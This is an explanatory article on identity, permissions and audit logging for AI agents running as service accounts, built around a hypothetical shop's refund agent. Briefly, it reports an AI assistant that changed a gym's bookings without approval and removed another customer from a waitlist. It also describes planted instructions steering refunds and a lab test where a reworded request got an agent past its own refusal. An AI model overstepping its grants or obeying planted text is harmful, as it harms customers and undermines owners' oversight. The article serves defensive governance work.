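# Logging and Auditing the Tool Calls of AI Agents That Run as Service Accounts

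## Agents, tool calls and service accounts

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out steps towards a goal by calling tools. A tool is a function outside the model, such as a database query, a payment or an email. Without tools, a model can only produce text. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes an office where the model suggests a list of steps and a person carries them out one by one. With tools, the program takes the steps itself. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes agents as systems that decide and act with limited human supervision. Often, therefore, nobody is watching when an agent acts, and anyone who later wants to know what it did depends on records.

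Consider an online shop that uses an agent to handle refunds. Customers write to it in a chat window, and it has three tools.

| Tool | What it does | What the shop has approved |
|---|---|---|
| lookup_order | Reads an order: items, price, delivery date, customer's email address | Any order in the shop's database |
| issue_refund | Sends money back to the card that paid | Up to the price of the order; above £200 only after a member of staff approves |
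| send_email | Sends an email from the shop's address | Only to the email address on the order |

Each entry in the last column is a tool grant, a standing permission for one agent to use one tool within a stated scope. The head of customer service owns the agent. She requested it, approved the three grants and is responsible for what it does. The agent logs in to the shop's systems as refund-agent, an account that no other program uses.

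### One tool call, step by step

A customer writes that the kettle in order 58213, which cost £42, arrived broken. The message goes first to the harness, the software around the model that passes its tool calls to the tools and returns the results. The harness sends the model the message and a description of each tool: its name, a few sentences on its purpose, and a schema, which formally lists the arguments it accepts. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers building on its Claude models, explains that the model never receives the code behind a tool. It has only the description and, later, the result. So if someone rewrites the description of the refund tool, issue_refund, the agent may start to use the tool differently even though the payment code has not changed.

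The model responds with a structured request that contains a unique identifier, the name of a tool and the input for it, according to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*. Here the tool is lookup_order and the input is the order number. Nothing has happened in the shop's systems yet, because the model "never runs anything on its own", as Anthropic puts it.

The harness now runs the tool by sending a query to the order database. It attaches a credential, which is a secret or token that proves the query comes from refund-agent. The model doesn't need to see the credential. The database checks the credential, checks that refund-agent may read orders, and returns the order. The harness passes the result to the model with the identifier of the original request, so that each result can be matched to its request when the model has made several at once.

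With the price and delivery date now in its input, the model asks for the refund. In the format of the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for tool calls, the harness would send roughly this (some required details about the sending program are missing here):

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 2, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "issue_refund",
            "arguments": {"order_id": "58213", "amount": 42}}}
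```

The payment service refunds £42 to the customer's card and returns a confirmation. The model outputs a call to send_email and receives another confirmation. It then writes a normal reply to the customer with no further tool call, which ends the loop after three tool calls for one refund.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a widely used standard by which agents discover and call tools that servers offer. A payment provider can run one MCP server, and any compatible agent can list its tools and call them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories, dating from November 2024 to February 2026. The project behind the standard, Model Context Protocol (2026), reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main developer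 kits when it released a new version of the standard in July. That version removed sessions, so each request now travels on its own. When a request goes over the web, the tool's name sits in a header, where a gateway (a checkpoint outside the agent through which tool calls must pass) can read it without opening the message, which makes calls easier to check. Without sessions, however, nothing in the protocol links a refund to the lookup that came before it, so whoever keeps the records must do so. The specification recommends that client software log tool usage for audit purposes, but only in one line of a list of security advice.

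A tool call is any request by an agent to run one tool with given arguments, whether the system allows it, refuses it or fails to complete it. Suppose the model asks to refund £420 for the kettle instead of £42. The payment service refuses, and the harness returns the error to the model. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that covers tool calls, recommends returning such errors so that the model can correct itself and try again. The model then asks for £42 and succeeds. Both requests are tool calls, and someone investigating why the agent tried to refund ten times the price will care more about the refused one.

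The request the model produces can also differ from the one the service receives. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* advises developers not to make the model fill in arguments that their code already has. If the harness already has the order number, for example, it can offer the model a submit_refund tool with no arguments and add the number itself. A log of the model's output alone would then show that a refund was requested, but not for which order. Some tools run entirely outside the shop's harness. Anthropic runs web search and code execution on its own servers, where one request can trigger several searches, and the shop usually sees what ran only after it has finished.

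### Service accounts

The account refund-agent is a service account, which means that it belongs to a program rather than a person and has its own credentials and permissions. Organisations used service accounts for jobs such as nightly backups and payroll runs long before they had agents. Google Cloud's guide to managing service accounts describes them as accounts for software that has to reach resources or perform actions without a user's involvement. Google's service accounts have no password and cannot sign in through a browser. According to Google Cloud's *Service accounts overview*, an administrator can instead attach the account to the machine on which the program runs, have an outside identity system confirm the program's identity, or create a key that the program presents.

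For governance, the most important difference between employee accounts and service accounts is how they are administered. An organisation opens an employee's account when she joins, changes it when she moves department and closes it when she leaves. A service account isn't tied to an employee, so none of these events affects it. Google Cloud recommends managing the account together with the application that uses it, and warns that service accounts tend to gain more access as applications grow, partly because people forget to revoke access the program no longer needs.

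Google's guide also describes a service account as both a principal and a resource. A principal is any person, organisation, agent or service whose authority an action can carry, so the shop can permit refund-agent to issue refunds, just as it can permit a member of staff. Because the account is also a resource, other principals can gain the right to act as it. An engineer with that right could send a friend £150, and the payment service might record only that refund-agent did it. Sharing an account causes similar trouble without any bad intent, since Google's audit logs include the name of the service account but not of the application that used it. If the shop's stock-checking program also ran as refund-agent, an investigator might be unable to tell their actions apart.

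Agents usually run as service accounts for practical reasons. The harness is an ordinary program, and customers may write at three in the morning, when no staff are logged in. The agent can't borrow a customer's permissions either, because customers have no accounts in the payment system. Hosting platforms also make service accounts easy to use. Google Cloud's *Managing access for deployed agents* describes agents that run under either an account with default permissions or a custom service account.

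Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports on a survey of 228 IT and security professionals. Some organisations gave their agents more than one kind of identity: 52% used workload identities (identities for a running piece of software), 43% used shared service accounts, and 31% let agents operate under human users' identities. The survey also found that 68% could not clearly distinguish what agents did from what people did. It was small, and Aembit, which sells access management for agents, paid for it and helped write the questions, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. But even if the true share using shared accounts were half as large, many organisations would have agents whose actions they cannot reliably attribute.

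Some vendors are moving away from running agents as service accounts. Google Cloud offers a separate identity for each agent, which its *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime* describes as more secure than a service account. Specialists disagree about whether an agent is a kind of service account.

### Who is calling, and whether the call is allowed

When refund-agent presents its credential, the payment service has to establish who is calling (authentication) and whether the call is allowed (authorization). NIST defines authentication as verifying the identity of a user, process or device, and authorization as verifying that a requested action is approved for a specific entity. A request for a £350 refund should fail, even with a valid credential, if no member of staff has approved it.

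When an agent calls a tool, the model's choice to make the call is easily mistaken for authorization. Surapani and colleagues insist that it is not an authorization decision. In their words, "the model proposes", and the system around it has to decide whether to allow the call. They assume that models are unreliable judges of what they may do, which seems right for a program that regularly takes in text from strangers.

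A call can pass both checks and still be wrong. The kettle may never have been broken, or somebody may have planted an instruction in an order's notes that led the model to refund the wrong person. The payment service accepts the call because the credential is valid and £42 is within the grant. Anyone who finds the mistake will do so afterwards, from the records.

### Logs, traces, audit records and audits

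Nearly all of the shop's software writes logs, but these often don't record the refunds in a form that would settle a dispute.

A debugging log contains messages, such as "payment client timed out, retrying", that help programmers find faults in their software. They log more detail when something breaks and less when storage gets expensive. A performance trace follows one request through several systems and times each stage, called a span. For example, the lookup might take 80 milliseconds and the refund 640. Engineers commonly keep only a sample of traces, which is enough to find a slow service but little help when a customer disputes a particular refund, because its trace may not have been kept.

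An audit record is an entry about one event, which an organisation keeps so that someone else, such as an accountant, a regulator or a court, can later establish what happened. That reader will probably never have seen the software. NIST's glossary entry for *audit log* includes the definition "documentary evidence of specific events". CSF Tools' *03.03.02*, which reproduces a NIST requirement, lists what such a record must contain: the type of event, when and where it occurred, its source, its outcome, and the identity of whoever or whatever was involved. For the kettle refund, the record might read "refund-agent called issue_refund on the payment service for order 58213, £42, 3 March, 14:07, succeeded". An agent's record needs more than these minimum fields.

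The distinction depends on whether the entry contains enough information to reconstruct the call, and whether it is still there and unaltered when someone needs it. It has little to do with file format. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that audit records can travel as spans through an organisation's existing tracing systems. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of a log that shows an agent called a database but omits the query and the data that came back, so nobody can reconstruct the call. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) adds that the harm lies in a sequence of actions rather than a single one. A £42 refund looks harmless in isolation, and it may take the lookup before it, and the customer's message before that, to show that the order belonged to somebody else.

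The shop could keep excellent records for years without ever auditing them. NIST's *audit* entry describes an independent review and examination of records and activities to assess whether controls are adequate and whether the organisation complies with its own policies. For example, an accountant from outside customer service could take all of March's refunds and check that each one above £200 had an approval.

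### Three questions

The head of customer service, who answers for the refund agent, needs to be able to answer three questions about it.

A customer who never received her £42 will ask what the agent did, and so will the accountant who finds £42 too much going out. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes it a principle for agents in general that authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both while it runs and afterwards.

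The payment service receives the same name, refund-agent, with every refund request, which doesn't show on whose authority the agent acted. A customer asked for the refund, the head of customer service approved the grant and, for larger sums, a colleague agreed to the payment. None of these people appears in the refund request shown earlier. The sequence of principals through which authority passed before a tool call is called its delegation chain. Giving the agent a separate identity only partly solves this. In Google Cloud's version, the logs show both the agent and the user when the agent acts on a user's behalf, but only the agent when it acts on its own authority.

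An agent's permission may no longer be justified if the agent or its tools have changed since the permission was approved. The head of customer service approved issue_refund for a certain model with certain instructions, and for a tool that worked in a certain way. Any of these can change the following week without anyone touching the service account. MCP lets a server change its list of tools over time, and Booth and colleagues asked industry whether authorization policies can adapt when an agent gains access to new tools and resources. Even a complete record of every refund would show only how the agent used its permission, not whether the head of customer service would grant it again today.

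## Which service-account practices fit an AI agent

Most rules for service accounts exist because people kept losing control of those accounts in the same few ways. The shop could apply all of these rules to refund-agent now. Some would work as well as they do for a payroll program, but others are meant for programs whose code determines what they will do, which isn't true of an agent.

The main rules come from three places. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53) is a catalogue of controls that US federal agencies must follow and many other organisations adopt. It often lets each organisation set the details, such as how long an account may sit idle. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (PCI DSS, 2024) is binding on businesses that handle card payments. Its requirements for "application and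 system accounts", another name for service accounts, became mandatory on 31 March 2025. The shop takes cards, so these requirements cover refund-agent if it can reach systems that hold or process card data. Google Cloud's guide to service accounts is non-binding advice to customers.

### The established practices

The rules start with an inventory, because nobody can govern an account they don't know about. AC-2, the account management control in SP 800-53, requires an organisation to document which types of account it allows and to specify each account's privileges. Google Cloud suggests putting the application's name in the account's name and a contact person in its description, so an engineer who sees refund-agent in a log can find out whom to call.

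The contact person matters because accounts often remain after the people who set them up have left their jobs. AC-2 requires organisations to assign account managers, approve requests for new accounts, and tell the managers when an account is no longer needed. PCI DSS also requires management to confirm periodically that each application account's access is still appropriate.

Google Cloud recommends a separate account for each program. Sharing an account muddles the logs and makes the account hard to close. If refund-agent also served the stock-checking program and the shop retired that program, nobody could be sure which permissions were safe to remove. A shared account also tends to collect the permissions of every program that uses it. Some Google services create a default account that may be able to read and modify everything in a project, and a program can end up running under it because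 nobody chose another.

People also share passwords and keys. If five engineers know the payroll program's password, none of them is accountable for what the account does. PCI DSS lets employees log in as a program only in exceptional circumstances, for a limited time, with a documented reason and management's approval. It also requires the business to be able to attribute every action to an individual, and bans passwords in source code for any account that a person could log in with. AC-2 requires an organisation that allows shared accounts to have a process for changing their passwords when someone leaves the group.

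Least privilege means giving an account only the access that its task requires. This limits the damage if someone steals the account's credentials, because the thief gets only that access. SP 800-53 applies the principle to people and to "processes acting on behalf of users", and PCI DSS extends it to application accounts. The PCI Security Standards Council also suggests keeping application accounts out of administrator groups and limiting which computers they work on and when they can be active.

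A credential that works for years can leak at any point in that time. Google Cloud discourages service account keys because anyone with a copy can use one, and the logs can't reliably show who did. According to Google Cloud's *Want your cloud to be more secure?*, which draws on a report from early 2023, project owners took no corrective action in 42% of leaked-key incidents after Google tried to contact them. A token that expires within the hour stops working even if its owner does nothing. PCI DSS is less strict, requiring businesses to change an application account's password whenever they suspect or confirm a compromise, and otherwise at an interval they set themselves. The PCI Security Standards Council suggests at least once a year.

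An unused account is useful mainly to intruders. SP 800-53 includes a control for disabling accounts that have expired, no longer belong to anyone, break policy, or have been idle for a set period. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *AC-2(3) Account Management* sets the idle period at 180 days and gives the university 24 hours to disable such an account. Google Cloud advises disabling an account for a while before deleting it, because a new account with the same name would not inherit the old one's permissions.

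Google's guide also has a rule about trusting code, which is important for agents. When an administrator attaches a service account to a machine, any program on that machine can normally obtain a token and act as the account. Google therefore tells customers to make sure that any code from users or remote storage is trustworthy, and to secure the remote storage at least as well as the account.

### The argument for treating agents as service accounts

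An AI agent is software that acts without a person present, so it needs its own identity and somebody accountable for it. The controls for such identities already exist, and administrators understand them. An organisation should therefore govern an agent as it governs its other service accounts.

In *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 NIST post, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo argue that many of the identity problems with agents are decades old. People share their own passwords with agents. Developers give agents long-lived keys, often because that is the fastest way to get a prototype running, and leave the keys in configuration files and logs. Teams grant broad roles and run agents under employees' own accounts. They also ask for human approval so often that people click "allow" without reading. None of these mistakes is specific to AI, and they would cause problems with a payroll program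 too.

Fisher and Galluzzo want each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, bound to the user or system that operates it, and they expect new standards to build on the existing ones. They don't go as far as calling an agent a service account, so their post is better support for applying service-account controls to agents than for using the term itself.

### An agent is software

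Approving an agent does not determine what it will do, although people tend to assume that approving a program means approving its actions. Suppose a shop used a fixed script to handle refunds. An engineer gave the script's account permission to refund any amount, because a line in the script capped each refund at the price of the order. That was careless, but it worked because the script did the same thing every time. If the shop replaces the script with an agent and keeps the account, the cap becomes a sentence in the model's instructions, and nothing forces the model to follow it.

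Auth0's *Why AI Agents Need Their Own Permission Model* (2026) makes the same objection in general terms. Service accounts are designed for deterministic behaviour, but an agent can make different tool calls when given the same prompt and data twice. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described a case that ABC News had reported in August. An AI assistant made unapproved changes in a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's explicit approval, and couldn't undo the removal. A script written to book classes probably wouldn't have included code to remove other customers.

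An agent's behaviour also depends on the text it reads. A fixed script handles a customer's message only as data, but a model may treat it as an instruction, which gives the message an effect rather like that of code. Google's rule about code then becomes impossible to follow. The shop would have to secure the source of every message as strongly as it secures refund-agent, and it can't because anyone can type into the chat window.

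Administrators have long restricted which commands an account may run, and Okta's *AI agents are not service accounts* (2026) describes a demonstration of this practice with an AI agent. The agent had read-only access and was investigating a server in the company's lab. When testers asked it to open the file that holds the server's password data, the model reliably refused. When they asked it to analyse a map of a program's memory, which sounds like ordinary forensic work, the model agreed after a few attempts, but the operating system blocked the command because the administrator's policy didn't permit it. This was one demonstration by a company that sells the product involved.

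The objections weaken the argument but don't make service-account controls useless. Auth0 concedes that service accounts can work well for agents, given strict scoping and run-time checks. A script is limited by both its code and its permissions, while an agent is limited almost entirely by its permissions.

### Software that acts alone needs its own accountable identity

Critics of the service-account model accept this and mostly want it taken further. In guidance from July 2026, Microsoft recommends giving every agent a dedicated identity, with a named owner and a documented purpose, instead of reusing a service account. The shop already comes close, since refund-agent serves one program and the head of customer service is accountable for it.

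An agent may also act for many users, and its own identity doesn't show which of them it was serving. Okta therefore argues that the access record should name both the person and the agent. Google Cloud describes the same gap in ordinary applications, where the log shows that a service account read some data but not which customer was using the application. It advises developers to write an extra log entry for each user. In Okta's demonstration, an employee logged in with a second authentication factor before the agent could get a token. The customer with the broken kettle has no staff login, so her part in the refund has to be recorded another way.

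Serving many users also creates a permissions problem. An optional control in SP 800-53 prevents chosen software from running with higher privileges than the person using it, because that person would otherwise gain those privileges indirectly. Refund-agent gives customers this kind of indirect privilege, because they can't issue refunds themselves but can ask the agent to do it. The shop can't apply the control without giving up the agent, so it has to limit what each customer can obtain through the agent, for example to refunds on her own orders.

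Sub-agents make it even harder to apply the idea of one identity per program. The Australian Signals Directorate notes that agents can in some cases create them to complete complex work. If refund-agent starts a sub-agent to check a courier's delivery records, and the sub-agent uses refund-agent's credentials, it can issue refunds too, and the payment service can't tell the two apart. SP 800-53 provides for accounts that a system creates automatically at run time for entities it did not previously know, but the organisation has to set the rules for those accounts in advance.

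In *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account*, Bradshaw (2026) recommends that organisations create and retire identities as dynamically as the agents themselves, but Microsoft advises keeping an agent's identity stable and time-limiting its permissions instead. Microsoft's approach seems easier for a small shop to audit, because the head of customer service would see one familiar name in the records instead of hundreds of temporary ones. A sub-agent with different tools should still have its own identity, or it will inherit permissions it doesn't need.

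### The controls exist, and administrators understand them

Organisations can already issue tokens that expire quickly and cover only a narrow set of actions, using standards that Fisher and Galluzzo point to. These are OAuth 2.0, which gives a program limited access without handing over a password, and SPIFFE, which gives running software an identity that other systems can verify. The Australian Signals Directorate and its international partners likewise advise aligning agents with existing cyber security frameworks, but they also advise limiting agents to low-risk tasks. A program that pays out money is hard to call low-risk, even with a £200 limit.

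It is less certain that administrators apply these controls. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops identity standards, told NIST that current practice in AI frequently violates foundational security principles. The widespread use of shared service accounts for agents suggests the same. Administrators who cannot keep keys out of configuration files for ordinary programs won't do better with agents just because the rules are familiar.

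Official guidance for agents is also unfinished. NIST plans versions of its SP 800-53 controls for single-agent and multi-agent systems, but as of October 2026 its project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, offered only an annotated outline for predictive AI. The page's name follows a September executive order that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage. NIST's separate project on agent identity is still soliciting comments, after its concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. For now, an organisation that wants to apply AC-2 to an agent must work out the details itself.

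### Least privilege for an agent

It is harder to tell which permissions an agent needs than which ones a fixed program needs. An engineer can read a fixed program's code and list the permissions it uses, but an agent's code doesn't determine which tools it will call. Google Cloud offers recommendations that identify permissions an account hasn't been using, but an agent's calls last month are an imperfect guide to next month's. It makes more sense for the head of customer service to consider the worst thing the agent could do with each permission.

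In an Auth0 example much like the shop's, a team gives a support agent the billing:write permission because the billing system offers nothing narrower. The agent's job is to make small goodwill refunds, but the permission also lets it cancel subscriptions and change payment methods. When someone asks for a full refund on a $10,000 order, nothing in the access system stops the agent from issuing it.

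Auth0's remedy is an authorization service that checks the amount as well as the type of action. The stored permission contains the agent's limit, say $50, and each request contains the proposed refund, say $75. The service then tests a condition:

```
refund_amount <= agent_limit
```

Since 75 is more than 50, the service refuses, and the software around the model can ask a person to approve the refund. If a request also contains a value for the limit, the stored value takes precedence, so a manipulated agent can't raise its own limit. The shop could enforce its £200 threshold in the same way, with a second condition for the price of the order.

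The approval threshold should not be too low. Fisher and Galluzzo warn that people who receive too many approval requests start to accept them by reflex. If the shop's staff had to approve every £5 refund, they would probably approve a £500 refund with just as little thought.

Permissions that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together, as Microsoft points out. The shop's grants have this flaw because the agent may look up any order and may send email to the address on an order. Suppose a customer persuades it to look up a stranger's order and include the details in an email about her own. Both actions are within the agent's grants, but together they reveal to one customer what another bought. Limiting lookup_order to orders that belong to the customer in the conversation would prevent this. The order database would have to enforce the limit, using a customer identity that the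 harness supplies and the model can't change.

Some traditional restrictions offer little protection for an AI agent. For example, an account that runs a nightly backup can be limited to certain hours, but the refund agent has to run at all hours because customers can write at any time.

### Credentials and removal

The method Google Cloud describes for giving programs short-lived credentials suits agents well. An organisation creates separate accounts for the parts of an application, each with only the access that part needs. One small component, the token broker, can request short-lived tokens for those accounts and passes them to the other parts. Auth0 recommends a similar arrangement for its support agent. When the model outputs a refund request, the software around it checks the request against policy before obtaining a token, which covers refunds for that customer and expires within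 minutes. The software never passes the token to the model, so a customer can't trick the model into revealing it.

Anyone who steals a short-lived token can still use it until it expires. NIST's post mentions the Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession standard, which ties a token to a cryptographic key so that the token is useless without the key. Neither measure helps if a customer persuades the agent to issue a wrong refund, because the broker will supply a valid token for any request that passes the checks.

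The practice of removing unused accounts also needs some adjustment. An idle period of 180 days is far too long for a sub-agent that exists for two minutes, and it may never flag refund-agent's account. If the shop moves refunds to another system but forgets to take down the chat window, customers will keep writing to the agent and its account will never look idle. The shop should therefore close the account when it retires the agent, even if the log shows recent activity. Microsoft adds that a shutdown must invalidate existing credentials and tokens, and advises organisations to practise shutdowns.

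An agent also makes other people's forgotten accounts more dangerous. Fisher and Galluzzo warn that even an agent with strictly limited permissions may find orphaned credentials and use them to gain more access. An organization can reduce this risk by removing old keys across its systems before it gives an agent a tool that can read files.

### What the two camps still disagree about

The arguments are less opposed than their titles suggest. Despite the title of its piece, Okta maintains that governing agents' access requires a new identity model, in which the principal is a person and an agent together, but no new tools. Bradshaw argues that a service account alone doesn't encode a sponsor, a mandate or a level of autonomy, but he considers the label in the directory less important than the controls attached to it.

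Much of the criticism concerns how organisations often run service accounts, with broad permissions, old keys and no clear owner. SP 800-53 and PCI DSS already require better practices. In Bradshaw's main example, which is hypothetical, a procurement agent with a reused account places improper orders and changes suppliers' bank details. The team had broken several ordinary service-account rules before the agent did anything.

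The vendors also have a commercial interest, since Okta, which owns Auth0, and Microsoft both sell identity and access management. That interest is clearest where Okta argues that one platform should both authenticate people and control privileged access, as its own does. Organisations that use separate systems would have to join two sets of logs in an investigation, but they can do so with shared identifiers, as Google Cloud already advises for software deployments.

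A reader commenting on NIST's post pointed out that permissions limit an agent's access but not how it uses that access, so a refund for an unbroken kettle would still go through. An employee can also misuse access, but, as Bradshaw notes, an agent can't attend ethics training or face discipline. The shop can only limit the size of such mistakes and keep records good enough to find them.

| Practice | Verdict | What it means for refund-agent |
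|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Needs changing | List the agent's tools, model and sub-agents as well as its account, and look for agents that run under staff accounts |
| Named human owner | Carries over | The head of customer service answers for the agent |
| One identity per program | Carries over | No other program uses the account, and a sub-agent with different tools gets its own |
| No shared credentials | Carries over | Staff never log in as the agent or lend it their passwords |
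| Least privilege | Needs changing | Systems outside the model check the customer, order and amount on every call, and the owner considers the grants together |
| Short-lived credentials | Carries over | Tokens expire within minutes; a yearly password change is too slow |
| Removal when unused | Needs changing | The shop closes the account when it retires the agent, without waiting for it to look idle |
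| Taking instructions only from well-secured sources | Fails | Anyone can write to the agent, so the limits must hold even when a message misleads it |
| Relying on reviewed code to keep a program within broad permissions | Fails | The model chooses the calls, so the payment service has to enforce the limits |

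## What a complete record of a tool call contains

A log of the agent's tool calls can be incomplete because it omits some calls or because its entries lack important details. If the shop logged every refund but left out the amounts, nobody could use the log to find a refund that was too large.

*Auditable Agents* measures these problems separately. The action coverage rate is the share of relevant actions that appear in the record at all. Record fidelity is the share of required fields that survive in an entry, averaged over the actions that do appear:

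```
coverage = relevant calls with an entry / all relevant calls
fidelity = average of (required fields present / fields required),
           taken over the calls with an entry
```

Each organisation decides which actions are relevant. In the paper, relevant actions are tool calls, database queries, approvals and similar events, but not every internal state of the model. For the shop, every call to any of the agent's three tools is relevant, whether or not it succeeded.

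Suppose the refund agent made 1,000 relevant calls in March. The log has entries for 940 of them, and each entry should have ten fields but has seven on average. Coverage is 940/1,000 = 0.94, and fidelity is 7/10 = 0.70. The 60 missing calls don't lower fidelity because it is averaged only over calls with an entry. Across all 1,000 calls, the log should hold 10,000 fields but holds 6,580, or about 66%, so a manager told only that "94% of calls are logged" would greatly overestimate how complete the log is.

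An average also doesn't show which information is missing. If every entry lacks the same three fields, the shop can't check any rule that depends on them. If half the entries have nine fields and half have five, fidelity is still 0.70, but the shop can check some refunds properly. Which 60 calls are missing also matters. A harness that writes an entry only after a tool succeeds will leave out the refused and failed calls, which an investigator may need most.

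The shop can't work out the log's coverage from the log alone, because missed calls aren't in it. For refunds, the shop can compare the log with the payment provider's list of payouts, but it won't find missing entries for calls that its own software refused, since those never reached the provider.

### Five conditions for a defensible audit

Coverage and fidelity determine whether an auditor can see what the agent did. *Auditable Agents* argues that she needs four more things to reach a finding that would stand up in a dispute.

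| Dimension | Auditor's question | Main measure | What it means for a £350 refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Coverage and fidelity | The order, the amount and the result |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Share of the run's phases that appear in the record | Whether an earlier attempt failed |
| Policy checkability | Did it comply? | Share of rules that the record can settle | Whether a member of staff approved it first |
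| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Share of actions with a full chain of responsibility | The customer, the agent and the colleague who agreed |
| Evidence integrity | Is the evidence trustworthy? | Strength of the protection against alteration | Whether anyone has edited the entry since |

Each condition can fail while the others hold. A log might record every refund in full detail but sit in a database that any engineer can edit, so an auditor has little reason to believe it. Integrity therefore supports the other four. Policy checks also depend on the record of actions and their context, because nobody can check a rule against an event that the log omits.

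The paper also considers whether the list should be longer. It treats timeliness as part of policy checkability, which already measures the delay before an auditor can detect a violation. It treats privacy as a limit on how an organisation designs its records, not as part of auditability. The paper argues informally, without proof, that five conditions are enough. It suggests no target scores and doesn't include a full audit of a deployed system using all five. For now, the framework is most useful as a checklist, and the shop shouldn't read much into whether its coverage is 0.94 or 0.96.

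### How one missing field can make a rule undecidable

The refund agent may not refund more than £200 without prior approval. This is a structural policy, a rule that a machine can check against the record. *Auditable Agents* allows three outcomes: the refund complies with the rule, the refund violates it, or the rule is undecidable because the record lacks information required for the check.

Suppose that on 3 March the agent refunds £350 for a coffee machine, and the log contains this entry:

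```
15:20  refund-agent  issue_refund  order 61774  £350  succeeded
```

The entry would be identical whether or not a colleague approved the refund at 15:18, so no program or auditor could tell from it whether the agent broke the rule.

According to the paper, a rule is decidable only if every field it needs survives in the record of at least one step that bears on the rule. Here, the rule needs the tool's name, the amount, the time of the refund, and the approval with its own time. The approval itself counts as a step that bears on the rule. If the approval doesn't survive in any of these records, the rule is undecidable.

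The proposition follows almost directly from the definitions. In practice, it means that the engineer who chooses the log's fields also chooses which rules the shop will be able to check a year later. If the format has no field for a refund's approval, logging ten times as many refunds in that format won't help, and nobody can fill in the field afterwards unless some trace of the approval survives elsewhere.

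The proposition is slightly too strict if read literally. If every refund in a month was below £200, the amounts alone would show that none needed approval, yet the rule would still be undecidable under the proposition.

A log can have high fidelity and still be useless for checking rules. Besides the approval rule, the shop requires that refunds not exceed the order's price and that emails go only to the address on the order. Suppose its log entries contain all ten required fields except approvals and tool results. Fidelity is 0.80, but none of the three rules is decidable from the log. Checking the approval rule requires the approvals, and checking the other two requires the price and address, which come from the result of lookup_order. The shop could look up the price and address in the order database instead, but someone may have changed the order since the call.

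Real logs have these gaps. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study that replayed existing agent logs through a program that checks rules about the order of events. The logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps. For rules that depend on earlier events, the program could only flag risky types of action, which at the shop would mean flagging every refund.

The shop also wants the agent to refund only goods that arrived broken, but no set of log fields lets a machine determine whether they did. The paper leaves such rules as an open problem.

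### The record, field by field

For the coffee machine, a record with ten fields might look like this:

```json
{"ids":       {"call": "c-7731", "conversation": "v-2048", "attempt": 2},
 "time":      {"requested": "2026-03-03T15:20:04Z",
               "finished":  "2026-03-03T15:20:05Z"},
 "agent":     {"name": "refund-agent", "version": "14", "model": "model-a-02"},
 "tool":      {"name": "issue_refund", "definition_version": "6"},
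 "arguments": {"order_id": "61774", "amount": 350},
 "policy":    {"decision": "allowed", "rule": "refund-over-200", "version": "3"},
 "approval":  {"id": "a-311", "by": "staff-17", "time": "2026-03-03T15:18:40Z",
               "covers": "order 61774, 350", "times_used": 1},
 "result":    {"status": "refunded", "payment_ref": "p-90412"},
 "error":     "",
 "parent":    "c-7730"}
```

**Identifiers** let an investigator match a call with its result and with entries in other systems' logs. The harness should assign them, because text that a tool returns may be false. In the replay study, a simple check on where information came from failed in most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged, because of one planted line of text. Tying each result to the call that produced it solved the problem. The payment service can log the same identifiers only if the request carries them. Model Context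 Protocol's standard place for the identifiers that tracing systems use is a part of each request called `_meta`.

**Times** show the order of events. The rule requires prior approval, so a refund made at 15:20 and approved at 15:25 violates it. If the harness and the approval system use different clocks, a difference of a few minutes could make a valid approval look late.

**Agent and model versions** show which software made the request. The agent's version should change whenever someone edits its instructions, because new instructions can change its behaviour as much as a new model can. If wrong refunds begin on the day version 14 goes live, the shop can start by checking what changed in that version.

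**The tool's name and definition version** show which description of the tool the model had at the time of the call. The record needs the version because someone can rewrite the description of issue_refund without renaming the tool. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* recommends storing a hash of each tool's schema. The hash is a short string that changes whenever the schema's text does.

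**Arguments** show what the agent asked for. The harness can fill in or change some of them, so the entry should contain the arguments the payment service received and mark any values the model didn't supply. Otherwise an investigator might blame the model for a wrong order number that came from the harness.

**The policy decision** shows whether a check allowed or refused the call, and which version of which rule it applied. Without this field, an auditor can't distinguish a refund that passed the check from one that went through while the check was switched off.

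**The approval** record must show who approved the refund, when, and exactly what that person agreed to. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also records how many times the agent has acted on each approval, which would reveal a second £350 refund that reused the first one's approval. The approval may be in a separate system as long as it names the refund it covers. If the agent made two £350 refunds that afternoon and the approval system shows only "approved, £350", nobody can tell which one was approved.

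**The result** shows what happened after the request. For issue_refund, it includes the payment reference, which lets an accountant find the payout on a bank statement. For lookup_order, it is also evidence of the information the model had when it chose the refund amount.

The error field explains why a call failed. It should be present but empty when a call succeeds, so that a reader can tell a call with no error from one whose errors weren't recorded. The approval field should also be present when a call needs no approval. For example, a £42 refund that needs none should have an entry such as "not required".

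**The parent call** is the earlier call that led to this one. Here it is c-7730, a first attempt that the payment service refused because nobody had approved it yet. An investigator can follow the chain from there back to the order lookup.

A full record also needs the delegation chain, and some of these values are personal data that the shop may have to redact.

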